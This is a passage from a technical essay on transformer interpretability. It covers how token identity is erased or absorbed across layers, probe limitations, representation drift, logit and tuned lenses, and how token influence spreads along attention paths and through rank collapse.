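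They interpret the drop as a sign that the model is combining the tokens into one item of an internal vocabulary. To test this, they scored every sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9, then used the scores to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into sequences. For Llama-2-7b, this produced roughly 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b the figure was only 5 percent, though its list also contained plausible units such as "gold medalists". The method found very few of the articles' multi-token words, under 2 percent for Llama-2-7b. So although erasure is clear on average, it is not a reliable way to detect individual words.

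### Loss or absorption into a larger unit

If the model replaces "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" with a representation of "northeastern", the state at the last piece no longer directly represents the token "astern", but it holds a more useful description, that of the whole word. Anyone who knows the word and the tokeniser can still work out the pieces.

The strongest evidence that this happens comes from an experiment that changes the states instead of only decoding them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally a single token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then compared the state at the last piece with the state of the intact word near the top of the network. The model's predictions were more alike when the two states were more similar. In the fifth of words with the most similar states, the split and intact versions led to the same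 most likely next token 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the fifth with the least similar states.

To find where the model combines the pieces of a word, they paired splits that end in the same piece, such as "po" + "or", which the model reassembles well, and "err" + "or", which it reassembles badly. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the first run into the second and let the second run finish. If a late state then resembled "poor", the component had carried the missing information. In Llama-2-7b, the attention output of the second layer alone closed 53 percent of the gap on average. The same exchange had about an eighth of the effect in ordinary two-word phrases, where there is nothing to reassemble. The second layer's feed-forward block then combines the incoming signal with the local piece. All twelve models they tested work in these two stages,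 which take between one and five layers in models with rotary embeddings and between five and ten in models with learned position vectors.

The early layers of Llama-2-7b are also where Feucht and colleagues saw tokens become harder to read, so absorption is a natural explanation. It would also explain why their probes failed. A probe can read "astern" from a representation of "northeastern" only if it has learned that the word ends in that token, and the median test sequence never occurred in the training data. For an unseen sequence, the probe could identify a token only if it was still present in its usual form.

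This argument has gaps. Busigin and Pinter needed the intact word for comparison, so they could study only words that have a single-token form. This excludes the names and long words in which Feucht and colleagues found the erasure. Reassembly can also fail. After "ad" + "vanced", the model continues much as it does after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft", as if the "d" had begun the word "draft".

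*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) extends the finding to a more extreme split, in which models receive text as single characters. It compares the models' states with the embeddings of the usual tokens. Depending on the model and dataset, between 51.1 and 96.8 percent of the usual tokens were recoverable from the states, although none of them had been in the input.

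The model doesn't lose access to the original tokens after absorption either. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues describe two sets of attention heads that copy earlier text. One set attends to the ends of words and copies them whole. The other copies token by token, which the model needs for nonsense strings. When the researchers disabled the second set, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The heads may get this verbatim information from other positions or from layers before the erasure, but some of it seems to survive at the word's last token. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that one projection of a word's last-token state brings out its meaning and another brings out its surface form. The first works best for relations such as countries and their capitals, and the second for spelling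 changes such as "quick" to "quickly".

### Measurements on newer models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes for token identity at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two text-embedding models. The probes compared each state with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, a harder task than the one Brunner and colleagues set for BERT. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end.

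Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 have causal masks, so a position that has lost its token can't get it back from other positions. Some of the recovery may come from better guesses based on the preceding words, but the rest must come from information that was already in the middle layers in a form the linear probe couldn't read. The low point at mid-depth in these models is therefore at least partly due to a change in encoding.

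The middle layers also remained sensitive to the exact words. Rizwan and colleagues gave the models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. The state for this last sentence was most often too close to the original's in roughly the same layers where the probes had the most trouble identifying tokens. A token can evidently still affect a state when a linear probe can't identify it.

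Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, defend the opposite view, that models really do lose track of their tokens. They trained a Llama-style model with a billion parameters and compared sentences that differed in a single token, such as "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The two states at that token stayed very close together through most layers and moved apart only near the end, and pairs of numbers remained close even there. The researchers point out that this limits what a feed-forward block can do. Let δ be the distance between the two states, *C* the distance that their outputs ought to have, and *L* the largest factor by which the block can stretch a distance. Then the block must get at least one of the outputs wrong by

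(*C* − *L*δ) / 2

or more. With δ = 0.01, *L* = 10 and *C* = 1, the error is at least 0.45. A block could escape this with a larger *L*, but it would then amplify every other small difference too.

The bound is correct, but it concerns how hard two tokens are to tell apart. Jaiswal and colleagues go further and call the distinction permanently lost, which their own measurements contradict for the pairs that separate near the end of the network. The two sentences are identical before the differing token, so the late separation must come from a difference that was still present at that token's position. The raw distances may also make the pairs look closer than they are in early layers, where the state vectors are shorter.

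Their remedy gives every layer direct access to the token through additional lookup tables. With 24 tables, the billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 63.7, and its prediction loss improved far more for rare tokens than for common ones. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that ordinary transformers have trouble using token identity in their deeper layers. The tables also add parameters and give rare tokens more training signal, and either could improve the scores of a model that had lost no token information.

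### What a failed probe can prove

A failed probe shows only that a particular type of decoder, with particular training data, could not read the token from that state. The token's information may be gone, or it may be there in another form. Similarly, linear probes on models such as Llama-3-8B detect whether a statement is true most accurately from the middle layers and less accurately from later ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the later layers lose that information or hold it in another form.

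When a probe fails to find information, the model's own behaviour can sometimes show whether the information is missing or is stored in a form the probe can't read. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes three kinds of probe for the digits of the result in models trained on arithmetic: a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and a probe that assumed digits lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For some models, the circular probe did much worse than the models themselves did on the task. A model can't reliably produce digits that it doesn't represent, so the paper concludes that the digits were there but not arranged in a circle. This check works only for information that the task requires, so it can't be used for a token that the model doesn't need to repeat.

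More powerful probes reduce the uncertainty, but a large enough decoder may learn to infer the token from traces of its context, in which case its success doesn't show that the token itself is readable. Comparing it with a decoder of the same kind that receives only the surrounding words helps show whether this is happening.

A successful probe also doesn't show what the model uses. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two sets of directions in the states of Llama-3.1-8B sorted the model's failures on medical questions into three types almost equally well, with 51.2 and 51.5 percent accuracy. These accuracies can't show which set, if either, the model relies on. Busigin and Pinter could show that the second layer's attention output matters for reassembling a word because they replaced that output and the later states changed.

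## Representation drift: information that changes form between layers

Representation drift is a gradual change in how states encode information from layer to layer. Drift can make a decoder built for one layer fail at another, but a suitable decoder can still recover the information, which no decoder can do once the information is lost.

### A rotated vector

Suppose a state has two coordinates and encodes whether a token is "red" or "blue". At the input, "red" is (1, 0) and "blue" is (0, 1), and a decoder labels each state by its larger coordinate. Each layer rotates the states anticlockwise by 30 degrees. After one layer, "red" is at (0.87, 0.50), and the decoder still labels it correctly. After two layers, it is at (0.50, 0.87), and the decoder labels it "blue". It now labels both words "blue", so if they are equally common, it is no more accurate than guessing. But the two states are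 as far apart as they were at the input, and a decoder that first rotates them back by 60 degrees identifies both.

If a layer instead kept only the sum of the two coordinates, both words would become the number 1, and the information would be lost because no decoder could tell them apart.

A transformer layer only adds to a state, but the addition can rotate it. Adding (−1, 1) to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), a quarter turn. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs. Residual connections discourage this by making it easy for a layer to leave the state as it is. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also discourages it by favouring many small changes over one big one. Both suggest that the encoding should change gradually.

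### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To predict the next token, a model normalises the final state at a position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which gives every vocabulary item a score, or logit. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post, applies this last step to a state *h* from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) *W*

The model would add the outputs of all the remaining layers to *h* before decoding it. The lens sets these outputs to zero. It is therefore a decoder built for the last layer and works on earlier layers only to the extent that they share the last layer's encoding.

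The logit lens worked well on a 48-layer GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then settled on the final prediction. The states stopped resembling the input tokens almost at once. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the rare word in some form detailed enough to copy, so a poor match between a deep state and the input embedding is weak evidence that the token's information is lost.

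The logit lens is much less reliable on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top choice was often the input token itself. The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's real output, and used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart the two averages were. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the averaged outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes.

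Their tuned lens adds a correction before the decoding step:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Each layer has its own matrix *A* and vector *b*. The vector stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. For the two colours after two layers, *A* would rotate them back by 60 degrees. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's own final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next word, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

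The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that direct decoding of the middle layers was right only 5 to 8 percent of the time, and that one learned linear map per layer raised this to between 30 and 36 percent. When the same study traced how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst", the learned maps showed the relevant computation six layers earlier. Such a map can only re-express what a state already contains, so the information was present at those depths in a form the logit lens couldn't decode.

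Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ran the remaining layers. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

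### How fast the encoding changes

The covariance matrix of a layer's states describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Belrose and colleagues compared these matrices for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, using a cosine similarity that ignores the overall length of the states. Two coordinates with extremely high variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With these removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart.

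Covariance is only an indirect sign of drift. If a cloud of states has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and a layer rotates it by 90 degrees, the similarity between the old and new covariances falls to 8/17, or 0.47, although every state is still recoverable. The similarity can also fall because information has been lost. A cloud with equal variance in every direction has the same covariance after any rotation, so the measure would miss that drift.

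A more direct test is to apply one layer's decoder to another layer. The tuned lenses for Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a small increase in error. The increase was larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), which suggests that both measurements reflect the same gradual change.

These lenses predict the next token. Brunner and colleagues ran a similar test in BERT for the identity of the input token, training a linear decoder on one layer and applying it to all the others. The layer 1 decoder's accuracy fell steadily with depth, to below 70 percent at layers 11 and 12. The layer 12 decoder identified 94 percent of the tokens at its own layer, and its accuracy rose with almost every step back towards the input.

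If BERT merely rotated its states, decoders should transfer about as badly from late layers to early ones as from early to late, because a 60-degree turn is equally disruptive either way. A likelier explanation is that some directions carry token identity through the whole network while others carry it only in early layers. A decoder trained on layer 12 has to use the lasting directions, which also exist in earlier layers. It should therefore transfer better than one trained on layer 1, which can rely on directions that later layers fill with other content.

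Even the decoder from layer 11 did much worse on layer 12, BERT's last layer. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. The asymmetry was reversed in Pythia, where lenses trained on layers with the two extreme coordinates did worse on the earlier layers without them than lenses from those earlier layers did on the later ones. Late decoders therefore don't always have the advantage, and a few unusual coordinates can determine which direction transfers better.

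### Change that isn't re-encoding

Voita and colleagues measured the change between consecutive layers with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of coordinates in one layer that correlate with combinations of coordinates in the next. The score is 1 if the states of the two layers are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they are uncorrelated. It therefore doesn't detect the simplest kind of drift, and the rotated colours would score 1 at every layer.

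None of the three six-layer models that Voita and colleagues studied behaved like this. In the translation encoder, the distance between consecutive layers shrank steadily towards the top. In the left-to-right and masked language models, the distance didn't change steadily, which they link to these models first taking in context and then discarding information that isn't needed for the prediction. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in the translation and left-to-right models, although this difference faded towards the top of the left-to-right model.

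The score must reflect something other than linear re-encoding, such as information arriving from other positions, information being dropped, or a nonlinear change of form, but it can't distinguish between these. A large distance between two layers therefore doesn't prove that information was lost. It does show that drift in the narrow sense, meaning a rotation or another linear change of coordinates, can't explain everything the layers do.

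### Phases across depth

In newer models, the rate of drift varies across layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found the directions in which each layer's lens changes the state most, then measured how well these aligned with the next layer's directions. On average, the alignment rose over the first 20 percent of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59 percent, and fell over the last 21 percent. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase.

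In the same models, the tuned lens identified the eventual top token much earlier than the logit lens did. After the first layer, the tuned lens was already correct at a fifth to a third of positions, while the logit lens was correct at about 1 percent in the first phase. By the middle phase, the tuned lens was correct at about 56 percent of positions and the logit lens at 3 to 10 percent. The logit lens reached 30 to 50 percent only in the last phase, as the layers made much larger additions and turned the prediction towards the form that the unembedding matrix reads.

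The tuned lens's success in early layers calls for some caution, because a linear map can learn that "York" often follows "New" and so guess many next tokens from the current one before the model has done much computation. Lombardo and colleagues also describe their phases from correlations alone, without intervening on the states.

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) likewise reports that states in several architectures shift from being based on the input to being based on the output. It attributes this shift to a conflict between the residual connection, which keeps the current token in the stream, and the training objective, which is to predict the next one. When a 12-layer model could learn where to weaken its residual connections, it weakened them mainly at the final layer.

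It is less clear why the middle layers use a form that the output step can't decode. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a large set of directions in the residual stream barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix. A model could use these directions to hold intermediate results without pushing its prediction towards those results.

### What the tuned lens misses

The tuned lens learns to match the final output, and this makes it poor at showing intermediate steps. Researchers at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. They built an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces *A* with the average effect of a small change in the state on the final states at the same and later positions:

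*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

The average is over a thousand prompts. Setting *J* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At one position in the sentence, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively deeper layers, then to the next piece of the sentence. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the readouts for this model are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of its depth. Readouts from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers converge on the upcoming output.

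The tuned lens also does poorly on content that isn't text. *LatentLens* (2026) applies it to image inputs in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three.

A lens shows only the information that affects its output scores, so it misses much of the state. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a particular object was in an image. Linear probes on the full states recovered nearly all the tested properties, including the colours of background objects that the question didn't mention. The tuned-lens scores of the two main answers, tracked across layers, retained much of this information but not all.

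Information can steer a model even when the logit lens cannot read it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed the average difference between a model's states with and without worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and added it to the states in new runs. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model do the task although the logit lens had not found the right answer at any layer of the unmodified run. The additions worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas answers usually became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

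Nadaf argues that drift can't explain this, because a simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps in a follow-up test. But that lens rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it can't undo a general rotation. A decoder with a hidden layer found the answer in five of the ten original cases. In the other five, there may have been no answer to find, because the decoders were used on runs without the added vector, where the model may not have computed one.

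### What drift means for influence

An attention weight in a deep layer measures how much one position reads from another, not how much of the original word it reads. Suppose position 9 in layer 20 puts a weight of 0.4 on position 5, where the input word was "bank". By that layer, the state at position 5 may encode "bank" quite differently from the input. The attention head multiplies that state by its value matrix, which passes on some directions and suppresses others. With the same weight of 0.4, the head may pick up the word's meaning, its grammatical role or information from a neighbouring word. Brunner and colleagues raise a similar objection to adding up the attention a position receives over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of information in each layer.

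Drift by itself doesn't weaken a token's influence, as long as later layers read the new form. If a layer reads a state *x* by multiplying it with a weight vector *w*, and an earlier layer applies a rotation *R* to the state, training can rotate the weights as well:

(*Rw*) · (*Rx*) = *w* · *x*

In the two-colour network, the weights (1, 0) give a value of 1 for "red" at the input, and the weights (0.50, 0.87) give the same value two layers later. A head in layer 20 always reads the output of layer 19, so it doesn't need to handle the encodings of all the other layers. It may still receive the same word in more than one form, because information about a word that moved to a new position in an early layer has been processed differently from information that stayed in place.

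Training doesn't guarantee that later layers will read everything that earlier ones re-encode. Information in a form that no later component reads is present but has no influence. A layer may also shrink a token's contribution while changing its form, in which case the shrinking weakens the contribution, not the change of form. But the experiments show that a change of form doesn't generally stop later layers from using the information. When the Anthropic researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" in its intermediate layers, the model answered "Rugby".

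Drift undermines any measure that compares a deep state with the input embedding. After three layers in the two-colour network, "red" has turned by 90 degrees, so its cosine similarity to its own embedding is zero even though information about it remains. The same problem occurs in BERT, where a trained linear map finds many tokens in the deep layers that direct matching misses.

Measures based on sensitivity avoid this problem. A layer that rotates a state applies the same rotation to the state's derivative with respect to the input, which leaves the derivative's norm unchanged. Pure rotation therefore doesn't affect Brunner and colleagues' contribution shares, but stretching some directions more than others can. Measuring how the output changes when a token is replaced doesn't depend on the encoding at all. In an intermediate approach, Voita and colleagues stopped all other positions from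 attending to a token at one layer and measured how far those positions' states moved, using the score that ignores linear re-encoding. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, except in the lower layers of the masked model.

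## Whether influence weakens along long paths

A path between two distant tokens can have many hops, and such a path usually carries little influence because at each hop the new position takes in only a fraction of the old position's state. But a token affects the output through all its paths at once, and the number of paths grows so quickly with distance that their combined influence may not weaken in the same way.

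### What one path carries

With the attention weights held fixed, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, the fraction of a position's content that a path carries is the product of the path's edge weights. Suppose position 5 attends to position 2 with a weight of 0.3, and in a later layer position 9 attends to position 5 with a weight of 0.2. Then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of what was at position 2 reaches position 9 along this path. A position's attention weights sum to one, so if it attends to more than one position, each weight is below one. Every hop with such a weight makes the product smaller, and after ten hops of 0.1 each, only one ten-billionth of the original content remains.

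Residual steps don't cause this decline, because the residual connection passes the state on unchanged. The half-and-half convention gives each residual step a weight of only about 0.5, so the weight of even a path without hops shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻⁹ over 28 layers. But the convention also halves the weight of every hop, so this factor is roughly the same for all paths and cancels when they are compared. Replacing a residual step with a hop of weight 0.1 therefore makes a path about ten times weaker.

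In a real model, the product contains matrices as well as attention weights. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) uses the chain rule to write the final state's sensitivity to an input token as a sum over paths, with one Jacobian factor per layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one state changes the next. Each Jacobian includes value matrices, which can lengthen or shorten a vector. If they make it ten times longer, a hop with an attention weight of 0.1 doesn't weaken the signal.

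*AlphaToken* (2026), a method for estimating how much each token in a training example contributes to learning, counts only a token's direct effect and its effect through a single hop. It leaves out longer paths on the grounds that each further hop adds a Jacobian factor, so the contribution of a path with *m* hops falls in proportion to *d*^(−*m*/2), where *d* is the width of an attention head. For heads of width 128, the contribution shrinks by a factor of about 11 per hop. But this estimate covers only the effect a token has by changing attention scores, not its effect through the content that attention moves. It also applies to each path separately rather than to their total.

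Even between two single paths, the shorter one isn't always stronger. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows heads in Gemma 7B that concentrate their attention on one position, such as the previous token. If two hops each have a weight of 0.9, the path carries 0.81, about 16 times as much as a single hop with a weight of 0.05.

### Counting the paths

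To count the paths from position *s* to position *t* in a model with *L* layers, note that a path moves forward by zero or more positions in each layer, and that the *L* moves must add up to *t* − *s*. Draw *t* − *s* dots in a row and place *L* − 1 bars among them. The bars divide the dots into *L* groups, and the number of dots in each group is the move in that layer. Every path corresponds to one way of choosing which of the *t* − *s* + *L* − 1 symbols are bars, so

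number of paths = C(*t* − *s* + *L* − 1, *L* − 1)

With three layers and a distance of two, the formula gives C(4, 2) = 6 paths. A path can move two positions in one layer, or one position in each of two layers. The numbers for 28 layers are as follows.

| Distance from the answer position | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 10 | about 350 million |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 | about 1.3 × 10⁵³ |

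All 28 paths from the previous token have one hop and differ only in the layer where the hop happens. A token 100 positions back also has 28 one-hop paths, and all its other paths have more hops.

### Weak paths that add up

In the example network, the single-hop path from *s* to *t* carries 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Each two-hop path carries 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, a fifth as much, but the twenty two-hop paths together carry 0.2, four times as much as the single-hop path.

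The total across paths depends on how much of *t*'s attention goes to positions that have attended to *s*, and on how much information from *s* those positions hold, not just on the number of paths. If a hundred middle tokens equally shared the same 0.80 of *t*'s attention, each would receive 0.008, and each two-hop path would carry 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. The hundred paths together would still carry 0.2.

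In a deeper network, the balance between the number of paths and the weight of each depends on path length. In a 28-layer model, a token 100 positions before the answer has C(28, *k*) × C(99, *k* − 1) paths to it with *k* hops. If every hop has a weight of 0.01 and residual steps pass the state on unchanged, each of these paths has a weight of 0.01ᵏ.

| Hops | Number of paths | Weight of each path | Total weight |
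|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 10⁻² | 0.28 |
| 2 | 37,422 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 |
| 3 | 16 million | 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| 4 | 3.2 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 32 |
| 5 | 370 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 37 |
| 6 | 27 trillion | 10⁻¹² | 27 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.23 |
| 22 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

A single five-hop path is a hundred million times weaker than a one-hop path, but the five-hop paths together carry about 130 times as much influence as the one-hop paths together. As paths get longer, attenuation eventually outweighs the number of paths, and those with 22 hops, the average length, carry practically no influence even in total. The path length that carries the most influence depends on the hop weights. With hop weights of 0.001, two-hop paths carry the most, and with hop weights of 0.0001, one-hop paths dominate.

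Attention weights are nearly equal in an untrained model. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyses the equal case, in which position *i* gives a weight of 1/*i* to itself and to every earlier position. With 100 tokens, two layers and an equal split between attention and the residual connection, a token's total weight at the last position rises with its distance from that position, except for the last token itself. The first token has a total weight of 0.018 and the token just before the last has only 0.005, because the first has 100 paths to the last position and the other has 2. The last token has 0.255, almost all of it through the path that bypasses attention in both layers.

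Chowdhury derived an exact formula for any number of layers. Its shape almost perfectly matched the sensitivities measured in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B (rank correlation 0.99). In the trained version, the beginning and end of the text still had the most influence on average, but there were also sharp local peaks. When the test texts were excerpts joined together, these peaks fell on the boundaries between excerpts. Training thus changes how much individual tokens contribute in ways that equal weights can't predict.

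### A fixed total to share

A huge number of paths doesn't guarantee a large influence either. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) uses edge weights that sum to one at every position, including the residual connection. The products of these weights along each path therefore sum to one over all paths from all tokens to the answer position, whatever the depth of the model or the length of the text. So the 3 × 10²⁷ paths from a token 100 positions back have an average weight below about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. The totals in the table of hops exceed one only because residual steps have their full weight there. Dividing every total by 2²⁸ puts them on the normalised scale without changing their ratios.

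Tokens share this fixed total, and the answer position only partly controls how it is divided. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) distinguishes the direct connection between two positions from their "runway", which is all the indirect paths between them. The answer position sets its own attention weight on *s*, but it can't remove what the middle positions have already taken in from *s*. In the example network, cutting the direct connection would leave the 0.2 that arrives through the middle tokens. Those tokens always take in some of *s*, because softmax gives every position that the mask allows a weight above zero.

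This accumulation may not even change the attention weights. If the indirect paths add the same content to every position, they shift all of a position's attention scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Lee and Clark therefore changed the attention mechanism so that a position attends less to tokens already well represented in its immediate predecessor. They report consistent improvements in language modelling and information retrieval without adding parameters. This fits their account of indirect paths, although changing the attention weights could also help for other reasons.

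### The strength of paths in an image network

Veit and colleagues measured the trade-off between the number of paths and their strength in a trained image-recognition network with 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks. The network has C(54, *k*) paths that enter exactly *k* blocks, and this number is largest at *k* = 27.

To measure paths of a given length, they ran a batch of images through the network and picked *k* blocks at random. They sent the gradient, the derivative that training uses to adjust the parameters, back through those blocks and through the skip connections around all the others. They recorded its size at the input a thousand times for each *k* and found that it fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths that pass through 5 to 17 blocks,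 or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45 percent of all paths.

A simple model reproduces this range. If each block multiplies the gradient by *a*, all paths through *k* blocks together contribute

C(54, *k*) × *a*ᵏ

With *a* = 1/4, the peak is at about 11 blocks, and nearly all of the total comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. A single path through 11 blocks carries about 0.0000002 of the gradient, but there are almost 96 billion such paths. Together they contribute about 23,000 times as much as the one path that skips every block. The paths that contribute most are therefore shorter than the average of 27 blocks, but much longer than the shortest paths.

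Veit and colleagues confirmed that the longest paths are not needed for training. They trained a new network using a random selection of 23 blocks for each batch, so the average path passed through 11.5 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96 percent, which was not significantly different from the full network's 6.10 percent.

Multiplying the number of paths by their average gradient assumes that all these gradients point the same way. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If the directions were unrelated, the gradients of *N* paths would add up to only about √*N* times the size of one, and with *a* = 1/4 the largest total would come from paths through 3 blocks instead of 11. The experiment measured the sizes of single-path gradients, not their sum, so it can't show which path length contributes most.

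The figures may also not carry over to transformers because Veit and colleagues studied convolutional networks, whose blocks may weaken a gradient more or less than attention and feed-forward blocks do. They also counted blocks rather than hops, so we can infer little from their result about distance in the text. Their analysis still supports the general pattern, in which the gradient along a path shrinks exponentially with the path's length, but paths of an intermediate length can together contribute the most.

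### Attention without residual connections

Dong and colleagues examined what happens when no path can skip a layer. They proved that in a network of attention layers alone, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, the states at all positions become identical. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. If *r* measures how far the states are from being identical, each layer changes it according to

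new *r* ≤ *c* × *r*³, with *c* = 4β*H*/√*d*

Here *H* is the number of heads, *d* is the width of their query and key vectors, and β limits the size of the weight matrices. If *c* is 1 and *r* starts at 0.5, then *r* is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The exponent of *r* triples with every layer, so the convergence is doubly exponential. Averaging makes the states more alike, and similar states produce similar attention patterns, which make the next layer's averages even more alike.

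The proof guarantees collapse only if the states start close enough together and *c* is below one. With 12 heads of width 64, this requires β to be below about 0.17. In experiments, collapse occurred far more widely than this condition suggests.

Rank collapse removes the differences between positions, but it doesn't necessarily weaken a token's effect. Suppose there are two positions without a causal mask, and each gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4 in every layer. The first token's share of the second position's state is 0.4 after one layer and 0.48 after two, and it approaches 0.5 with more layers. The two states grow more alike because each token's influence spreads. With a causal mask, the first position can read only itself. If the second splits its attention evenly between the two positions, its own token's share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 over three layers, while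 the first token's share approaches one.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds the same tendency in causal models made only of attention, where the bias towards early tokens, which are far from the answer, grows with depth. Information from early tokens reaches later positions both directly and through the positions in between.

### What prevents the collapse

Residual connections create paths that bypass attention, and the path that bypasses every layer preserves the original differences between positions. Dong and colleagues proved that, as a result, infinitely many parameter settings avoid collapse at any depth. Their simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing. The proof shows that a transformer with residual connections can avoid collapse, but not that every such transformer does. Feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse by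 increasing the differences between states, which makes *c* larger.

Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the amount of mixing matters more than depth. In their simplified model, each layer takes a share λ of the new state from attention and the rest from the residual connection. If λ stays at 0.1 in every layer, all positions still converge to the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. If λ falls fast enough that its sum over all layers is finite, every position keeps part of its own token. Real models have finitely many layers, so neither result describes them exactly. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) also gives the residual connection an adjustable strength and identifies this connection as the component that prevents rank collapse.

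The attention mask affects the speed. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that attention alone still leads to exponential collapse under a causal mask or when each position sees only its neighbours. Their bound shrinks by a factor of

(1 − ε*ʳ*)^(1/*r*)

per layer, where ε is a lower limit on the attention weights and *r* now stands for the number of hops needed to reach every position from a common source. For a causal mask, *r* is 1, because every position can read the first token directly. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 if *r* is 1 and about 0.995 if *r* is 2. When information needs more hops to spread, the positions stay different for longer.

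Wu and colleagues also found that normalisation can help prevent collapse. They constructed value matrices for which it keeps the states apart even without residual connections, although collapse still occurs with some others. The value matrices can push a state away from the common direction, and normalisation keeps that push from fading over the layers. This corrects Dong and colleagues, who had argued that normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse because rescaling a matrix's rows can't raise its rank.

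### Rank collapse in trained models

When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the states collapsed rapidly. They caution that the removal also gives the feed-forward blocks inputs unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues ran trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, with their residual connections intact, on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They found that the states kept their full rank through all layers, although they became more similar in direction.

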